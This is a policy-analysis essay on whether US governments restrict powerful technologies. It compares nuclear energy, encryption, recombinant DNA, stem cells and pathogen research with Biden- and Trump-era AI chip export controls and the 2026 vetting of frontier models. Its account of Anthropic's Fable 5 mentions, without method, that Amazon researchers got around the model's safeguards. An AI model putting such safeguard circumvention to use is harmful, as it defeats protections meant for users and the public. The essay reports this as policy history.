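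Bills to write Obama's embryonic stem cell policy into law failed, which left later presidents free to change it. Trump left it in place in his first term, but in January 2026 NIH stopped approving new stem cell lines while it reviewed whether scientists still needed them (NIH, 2026). Researchers could keep using the 503 approved lines. NIH noted that applications had declined and that it had not approved a line since December 2023, so the pause may not have stopped much work.

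In April a group of Republican legislators asked NIH to end its human embryonic stem cell research completely, according to Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026). Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reported that the main society of stem cell scientists asked NIH to lift the pause, which the agency's director had called temporary. So far the change in severity is modest, but a permanent halt would also show a change of aim.

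The Dickey amendment has stayed in place throughout. Presidents disagreed about which embryonic stem cells the government would pay to study, but none could use federal money to extract new ones.

### Pathogen research

Some scientists make germs more dangerous in order to learn how a pandemic might start or how to prepare vaccines. People call this gain-of-function research, although the term has no settled definition. The research became controversial in 2011, when two teams reported making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

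In October 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In January 2017, days before Obama left office, his science advisers published guidance on how agencies could review such proposals one by one. That December, Trump's health department set up a review along those lines and NIH lifted the pause, so the restrictions eased under Trump but largely followed the Obama administration's plan.

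Joe Biden's administration tightened oversight again after the Covid-19 pandemic. Its May 2024 policy combined two overlapping sets of rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May Trump signed an order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In the same order, he told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

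This gives us an unusually good idea of what the other candidate would have done. If Kamala Harris had won, Biden's policy would almost certainly have taken effect the next morning. Some restriction would therefore have applied in May 2025 under either president, which fits the weak claim. The strong claim fails because Biden's policy would have had universities and agencies review risky projects, while Trump stopped funding them.

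The White House announced a tough policy on gain-of-function research but missed its September 2025 deadline for writing it. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Critics of the research began to worry that the administration would never impose meaningful limits.

The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. A project that might produce such an outcome can get federal funding only if a new independent body concludes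 that it won't fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The system is still being set up. The independent body was due in October and guidance for universities in mid-November, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The May 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are running.

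Both presidents wanted to prevent a man-made pandemic, but their policies differ in substance as well as form. The titles describe the difference fairly, since Biden's was a policy for "oversight" and Trump's is for "stopping". Biden tried to manage a kind of research that Trump treats as unacceptable.

 The severity rose sharply, and the aim shifted as well.

How strict the policy is in practice will depend on how reviewers interpret it. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would impede the response to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,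 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Trump's first administration loosened the rules in 2017, and his second tightened them in 2025 and 2026, so his character can't explain the whole history. In between, there was a pandemic that many of his supporters blamed on a Chinese laboratory, and his second administration had different officials.

The policy also has a large gap because it governs only research at institutions that take federal money. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping such work nationwide would need a new law. Private laboratories mostly have to follow only the rules for a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins. Congress enacted those rules in the 1990s and strengthened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. Purely computational research generally remains eligible for funding, even when scientists use software to design new organisms.

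### Six technologies compared

| Technology | Did the government restrict it? | Under how many presidents? | Did it reverse the policy? | Was military use evident early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Yes, by law | All 14 since Truman | Partly. Private ownership came in 1954, but secrecy stayed | Yes |
| Encryption | Exports only | Five from 1976, when public research took off, to 2000 | Mostly, in 2000, under Clinton | Yes |
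| Recombinant DNA | Mainly through conditions on federal funding | All nine since Ford | Relaxed from 1978, never abolished | Yes, though a treaty already banned biological weapons |
| Commercial internet | Very little | None restricted it broadly | No. The hands-off approach mostly lasted | Military origins, but no obvious weapon |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal funding only | All five since Clinton, with different limits | Yes, in 2009, with a partial pause in 2026 | No |
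| Dangerous pathogen research | Federal funding, plus a law on listed germs | Three since the 2014 pause | Loosened in 2017, tightened from 2025 | Yes |

The internet shows that states do not always restrict powerful technologies. Stem cell and pathogen research show that a new administration can change a policy substantially. But counting the rows is not a reliable way to estimate what share of powerful technologies governments restrict.

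Arguing from nuclear weapons and munitions risks selection bias. If the government had tightly controlled five of 20 powerful technologies, a writer who studied only those five would find control every time, although the true rate was one in four. The table is biased in the other direction, because four of its six rows were chosen because the structural argument tends to omit them.

If people call a technology powerful because the government controlled it, the rule that governments control powerful technologies is true by definition. Judging a technology by what people thought of it before they knew the outcome avoids this problem. By that standard, recombinant DNA belongs on the list of powerful technologies, since a national magazine put "Doomsday" in a headline about it in 1977. It should stay on the list even though the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared.

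Six cases are also very few, given that at least five things might explain the differences between them: military use, government origins, ease of copying, public fear and the president in office. Fearon's formula, cases minus causes minus one, leaves zero degrees of freedom. Even zero is an overestimate, because the cases aren't independent. Clinton appears in several of them, and the rules on pathogens grew partly out of the experience with recombinant DNA.

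All six cases come from the United States, and other countries can treat the same technology quite differently. In 1990 Britain passed a law that allowed embryo research under licence, while Germany passed one that made it a crime. American presidents mainly argued about funding and left private laboratories free to do the research. A study of the United States alone can't show which of these responses, if any, is normal.

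The three biological cases are also a poor guide to AI because the funding is different. Universities depend on federal grants, so the government can change what they do by attaching conditions to the money. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so the government has to influence them through contracts, export controls or new laws. This may make restrictions on AI either harsher or harder to impose than the rules on biology.

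### What an analogy can support

Hatz's review covers only works that draw on the nuclear domain. That scope is sensible for a review of one analogy, but it means the review can't be used to judge whether nuclear energy is a typical case. The existence of 43 such works reflects researchers' interest in the comparison, not how well it predicts policy.

Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology against people who think the two are too different. Many of the works use nuclear history to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to warn against approaches that failed, or to show that politicians once took radical proposals seriously. Even the differences can be useful, by showing people who design an AI treaty what to avoid.

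That defence doesn't apply very well to Grogan's prediction, because a forecast requires the cases to be alike in whatever caused the outcome. Some of the works include the caveat that nuclear history is a single case and that history provides no direct counterfactuals. Hatz also reports that people broadly agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear technology was dangerous but don't agree about AI, a difference that matters for prediction.

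### Does military use predict control?

A narrower rule might work better. Perhaps governments tolerate powerful general-purpose technologies, such as the internet, and restrict technologies with an obvious military use.

Barnett and Scher predicted in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) that governments would get more involved as AI became strategically important, "both militarily and economically", and doubted that a light-touch approach could last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They were right that government involvement would increase, and they made the prediction a year before the June ban. But in the earlier cases, economic importance often worked against control. It was the main reason for leaving the internet alone, and it helped end the export controls on encryption.

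The table gives the narrower rule only slight support. If a technology counts as controlled when the law imposed major limits on private people who took no federal money, then nuclear energy, encryption exports and the listed germs qualify. The government controlled three of the five technologies that were powerful in a general sense (all but stem cells) and three of the four that had an evident military use. The second share is higher only because it leaves out the internet, which someone who counted Arpanet as military use would include.

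A more persuasive reason to take military use seriously is that it gives officials tools and motives they would otherwise lack. Encryption was already on the Munitions List when companies began to sell it widely, so the State Department didn't need a new law to restrict exports. The NSA had long wanted to read foreign messages and had staff who could make its case, while nobody in government had a comparable role for online shops.

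Government origins alone don't explain the same pattern. The government built the first bombs and long dominated code-making, but it also built Arpanet and then gave up control of it. With only one such case, we can't conclude much more.

Military use doesn't have to lead to control of a whole technology. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to the DNA guidelines. It decided not to, because the international convention of 1972 already covered weapons made with the new techniques, as Johnson reported. Governments had banned the weapon and could leave most of the research to scientists. (The Soviet Union was secretly breaking the convention at the time, so the ban was less secure than the committee assumed.)

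If AI follows the same pattern, restrictions should concentrate on abilities such as hacking and designing pathogens, and leave most other uses alone. The order of June 2026 defines covered frontier models by their hacking ability. But dangerous uses are harder to separate from ordinary ones in AI than in biology or the early internet, where the military could move to its own network. The same model can often find a flaw in a power station's software and write a company's invoices, so the June ban took away both uses.

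## What changed in AI policy between Biden and Trump?

On 20 January 2025, control of US AI policy passed from Joe Biden, who had spent more than two years adding rules, to Donald Trump, who had promised to remove many of them. Social scientists call this kind of event a natural experiment because it changes one factor that researchers cannot change themselves.

The change from Biden to Trump is a flawed test of how much the president matters, because other things changed at the same time. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American reasoning models. AI models kept improving throughout 2025. Trump also started a trade war, and China responded by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, which gave it something to trade for American chips. DeepSeek would have released R1 whoever had won the election, but Trump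 chose to start the trade war, so its effects are arguably effects of the change in president.

### Chip controls before the handover

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips called GPUs, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. Later controls on these chips built on measures from Trump's first administration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), that administration mostly targeted particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei, by adding them to the Entity List, and American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list. In 2020 the administration extended the rules to foreign factories that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

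Biden kept this approach and added controls on whole classes of technology. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this "the most expansive export control action in decades". A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should seek as large a lead as possible over its rivals. It had previously settled for staying a couple of generations ahead, an approach he called a "sliding scale".

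The first version of the rule had a gap. It covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 BIS stopped relying on connection speed and used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

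A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and so did some smaller chips with high performance for their area. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added another 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.

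### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced its last big chip rule a week before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power through other countries by licensing chip exports worldwide. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the terms. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no limits, while those in China, Russia and a few other countries could expect a refusal. In most of the world, ordinary buyers could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security standards could buy far more, and orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence.

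The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. It was much milder than the ban of June 2026 because it restricted who could receive a copy of the model, but foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet.

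Companies were due to comply with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his staff not to enforce it. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), he called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department also objected that the rule demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

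We know fairly well what Kamala Harris would have inherited, as we do for Biden's policy on pathogen research, which Trump had stopped eight days earlier. She would probably have let some version of the diffusion rule go ahead, but foreign governments and American companies were protesting, and she might have raised the caps.

However, the department still had the same aim. On the same day, it warned companies about letting Chinese AI developers use American chips and promised a replacement rule.

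### The replacement, eighteen months later

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

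The Trump administration thus ended up tackling the problem the diffusion rule was meant to solve. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Any president who wanted the chip controls to work would have had to deal with this eventually, which is good evidence for the structural explanation. But Biden would have capped sales to most of the world, while Trump added country-wide licences for only five countries and left the others mostly alone unless a data centre served Chinese customers.

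Events strongly influenced the timing of the rule, which came soon after Republicans lost the midterm elections and after reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an alleged Chinese spy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to that scandal. Officials were also divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve chip sales faster. When his agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the new rule, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules like that, which suggests that the hawks had overruled BIS.

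The new rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. That control was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, at the time of the June 2026 ban. The government never published the ban order, so outsiders can't tell whether officials relied on the control.

### The H20 and the H200

Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, the best chip Biden had left available, by requiring a licence for it. Three months later it told Nvidia it could resume shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In August, after Huang met Trump, BIS approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

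The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the export control statute also bars BIS from charging fees for licences. It reported that some former officials objected to trading security decisions for money or concessions, because earlier administrations had refused to negotiate such trades with China. Trade talks affected other controls too. After China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies, BIS in July dropped a licence requirement it had imposed on chip-design software in May.

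On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100, which Biden had barred in 2022, and the same processing performance.

| From | President | Best Nvidia AI chip that US rules let China buy | Approximate TPP |
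|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Biden | A100 | 5,000 |
| October 2022 | Biden | H800, with slower connections | 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Biden | H20 | 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Trump | Only chips slower than the H20 | Under 2,400 |
| August 2025 | Trump | H20, under licence | 2,400 |
| January 2026 | Trump | H200, under licence | 15,800 |

Based on TPP figures calculated from Nvidia's published speeds, the largest tightening came in October 2023, in the middle of Biden's term, and the largest loosening came almost a year into Trump's.

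The table makes Trump's policy look a little more generous than it was, because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. By late 2025 Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, were more than twice as fast, and Trump kept those off limits to China. In effect he returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Both presidents controlled chip exports to China, but their policies differed in aim as well as severity. Biden wanted the biggest possible lead, while Trump seemed content to stay a generation ahead and make money from the sales.

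The formal rule followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that H200 licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to customers for use in the United States (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment.

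The laboratory requirement may also have been meant to let the government take its share without taxing an export. That same week, Trump put a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so those that stop at an American laboratory on their way to China count as imports.

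For months the H200 decision had little effect. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also holding up purchases. In August it began admitting H200s for ByteDance and Tencent case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). So in late 2026 the United States still allowed the sales in principle, but hardly any were taking place. Because Beijing also limited purchases, the sales figures are a poor measure of how strict Washington was.

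### Biden's reporting duty

Biden's main policy on the models themselves was Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks but required AI developers only to report. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

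A common approximation shows how big a model had to be:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Training a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. This would take 20,000 H100 chips about five months at a realistic 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

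No released model was known to have crossed that line when Biden signed the order. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The duty had some use before then because it also covered companies' plans, but it ended at about the time it would have started to apply to models the public could use. In September 2024 BIS had also proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

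Even if Harris had kept the order, it would not have given the government power to stop a release. Its reporting duty let officials know about upcoming models, but they would have needed some other power to restrict them.

Biden's administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it test new models before release.

### What Trump put in its place

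Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one of his own, which directed agencies to find and undo anything done under the old order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It kept making voluntary testing agreements and also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

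Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of its proposals were about removing regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. It promoted exports of the "full AI technology stack" to allies, from chips to applications, which was nearly the opposite of the diffusion rule's caps. But the plan also called for officials to close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. It called for the renamed institute to test frontier models for national security risks, though the administration didn't want to require companies to disclose what their models could do.

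On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. The order couldn't repeal any state's law by itself. Its immediate purpose was to protect companies from regulation, so it fits badly with a simple prediction that governments will tighten control over AI. A defender of the structural explanation could answer that the federal government was claiming sole authority over a technology it had come to value, but so far it was using that authority to prevent rules.

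### Scoring the handover

| Policy in place in January 2025 | What Trump had done by December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions on Chinese technology firms | Added 65 more Chinese organisations in March and September | Kept |
| Controls on chip-making equipment for China | Left the main rules in place | Kept |
| Limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips | Kept them, and signed a law that made them permanent | Kept |
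| Controls on AI chips for China | Tightened, then loosened in return for a share of sales | Altered |
| AI Safety Institute and voluntary testing | Renamed it and narrowed its work to security | Altered |
| Diffusion rule's worldwide limits on chips | Stopped enforcement before companies had to comply | Dropped |
| Diffusion rule's control on closed model weights | Stopped enforcement before companies had to comply | Dropped |
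| Duty to report training above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked on the first day | Dropped |

The totals of three policies kept, two altered and three dropped don't mean much, since they depend on how finely one divides the policies. Trump would look more like Biden if we counted each of Biden's chip rules separately, and less like him if we counted every task in Executive Order 14110.

The three policies that Trump kept were all aimed at China. Those he dropped would have placed duties on American AI developers or limited sales to countries that were mostly friendly. Someone who predicted in 2024 that the next president would keep restricting China's access to AI would have been right, but expecting him to keep supervising American developers would have been wrong, at least until 2026.

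### How much was bipartisan?

US chip controls on China have come to cover more kinds of product and transaction under both Biden and Trump, but the limits on the chips themselves have not tightened as consistently. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had expanded the controls since October 2022, though in fits and starts, and that "the long-term trend line is clear". People often describe US policy on AI and China as bipartisan for this reason. Yet in early 2026, a Chinese company with a licence could buy a processor more than six times as powerful as the best one it could buy when Biden left office.

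Agreement between the parties was stronger in Congress. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary with concerns about H20 sales. Ten days later a group of Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, did the same. The Senate also passed a measure that would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

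The letters had no visible effect, because Congress had given the decision to the executive branch. A consensus in Congress predicts policy well when Congress writes the rules, as it did for nuclear secrets. For chips, the consensus mainly predicted that Trump would be criticized if he loosened the controls. *The Straits Times* said the midterm defeat and the Nvidia scandal gave the hawks momentum, which suggests their views had mattered less while the president was politically stronger.

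### Were the models just not dangerous enough yet?

The best evidence for the leadership explanation is that Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, although AI models had become no safer that day. The diffusion rule is nearly as good an example, because it was already written and had a starting date, and the new administration stopped it two days before that date.

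Trump's election can't explain both H20 decisions, because he blocked the chip's export and then allowed it within a few months. Trade talks and Nvidia's persuasive chief executive explain them better. Particular people still mattered, but even someone who knew Trump would win would have struggled to predict these decisions.

Supporters of the structural view usually reply that the duties were dropped because models hadn't yet reached the level that alarms security agencies. A government can easily give up a reporting duty for a technology it sees mainly as a source of economic growth. The same administration changed its mind in 2026, when models became dangerous enough.

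The reply is plausible, and the China controls fit it quite well, since security agencies already cared about Chinese access to advanced chips. But Biden imposed his reporting requirement in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, and Trump removed it when the best models were considerably better. The two administrations therefore had different thresholds for acting, at least on reporting. The weak claim can still be defended with this reply, but only if we accept that the timing depends on who governs.

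A duty to report and a ban on foreign users may well be too different to compare, and Biden might have waited just as long before imposing a ban. It would help to know how the security agencies reacted when the reporting duty ended. If they argued for keeping it and lost, the new president overrode the permanent bureaucracy that Glennon thought was in charge. If they didn't much care, the models probably hadn't alarmed them yet.

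## Why did the Trump administration begin vetting frontier models in 2026?

For more than a year after Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement, his administration left decisions about releasing models to the companies. That began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

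David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said on a podcast, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks admitted there was some truth to the claim.

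The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. Both sides called the meeting "productive", according to Tom's Hardware, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic only in February. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan to review new models. Axios reported that some officials wanted the government to see each model first, without the power to block it. The companies cooperated, partly to avoid harsher measures.

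Trump was due to sign the plan on 21 May but cancelled at the last moment. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

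### What the order contains

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse, where companies and officials would share software flaws they found and coordinate repairs. He also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3, which covers the vetting, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to produce a classified test and threshold for covered frontier models, and to design the voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers can give the government early access to a model, ask whether a model they are still building will be covered, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

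Under the order, the 30 days run until the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. AsiaOne wrongly described them as a period before public release. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 shortened only this stage of the process, because Trump set no limit on how long the NSA could take to decide whether a model was covered, or on how long the public might have to wait after the partners received the model.

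Section 3(c), the clause on licensing, is also narrow. It only prevents officials from using Section 3 as their authority to require a federal licence for AI models. A White House official later cited the order as barring any mandatory federal licence, but officials can still use another law to require one, and Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already had. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

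### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models that ran on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how serious that was.

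Commerce had sent private export letters before, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it put models that had been under no export controls off limits to foreigners everywhere. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted earlier White House requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

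Because Anthropic had to switch the models off for all its customers, developers' automated work stopped partway through. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that some companies had rushed to replace Fable with rival products, including cheaper Chinese models.

The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because officials could check its users one by one.

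*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them.

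### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to officials since before the ban. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

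On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company submitted customer names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said Sol, the strongest version, had not crossed the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but not produced one that worked. OpenAI still agreed to the staggered release, but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

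The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed Biden-era testing institute, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and made many changes. On 7 July OpenAI announced the full launch of GPT-5.6, which went on general release on 9 July.

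The restriction lasted 13 days, but it may have delayed OpenAI's wider launch by less than that, because the company had already planned two more weeks of human testing first.

The Commerce Department had done most of the publicly visible work in both cases, although Section 3 of the order gives it only a consulting role. Lutnick signed the June letter, and an institute in his department tested GPT-5.6. The agencies that the order put in charge were still writing the framework.

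### Partner lists and a secret framework

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House had taken over choosing the early users of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had drawn up their own lists, Anthropic for Glasswing and OpenAI for a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays the claim that both lists now needed government approval. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners could join a rollout. The White House said participation was voluntary.

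CNBC relied on anonymous sources, so its account is weaker evidence than the events of June. But the account is consistent with those events, since OpenAI had already confirmed that officials reviewed its first customers.

The framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Only the hacking test and its threshold had to be classified. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the rest just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller developers had to guess which models it covered and who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign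 Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (quoted in Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one detail that got out, an exemption for cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Leicht had expected open-weight models to be among the first targets of restrictions, while Grogan had expected the government to want them freely available. So far the exemption supports Grogan's prediction. It also looks odd as a security measure, because someone who wants to attack a hospital would probably prefer a cheap model that no company can switch off.

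In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got. By 13 October the administration still hadn't released the framework, and Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether a developer under review could still share a model with foreign governments.

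### What Trump said in the autumn

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

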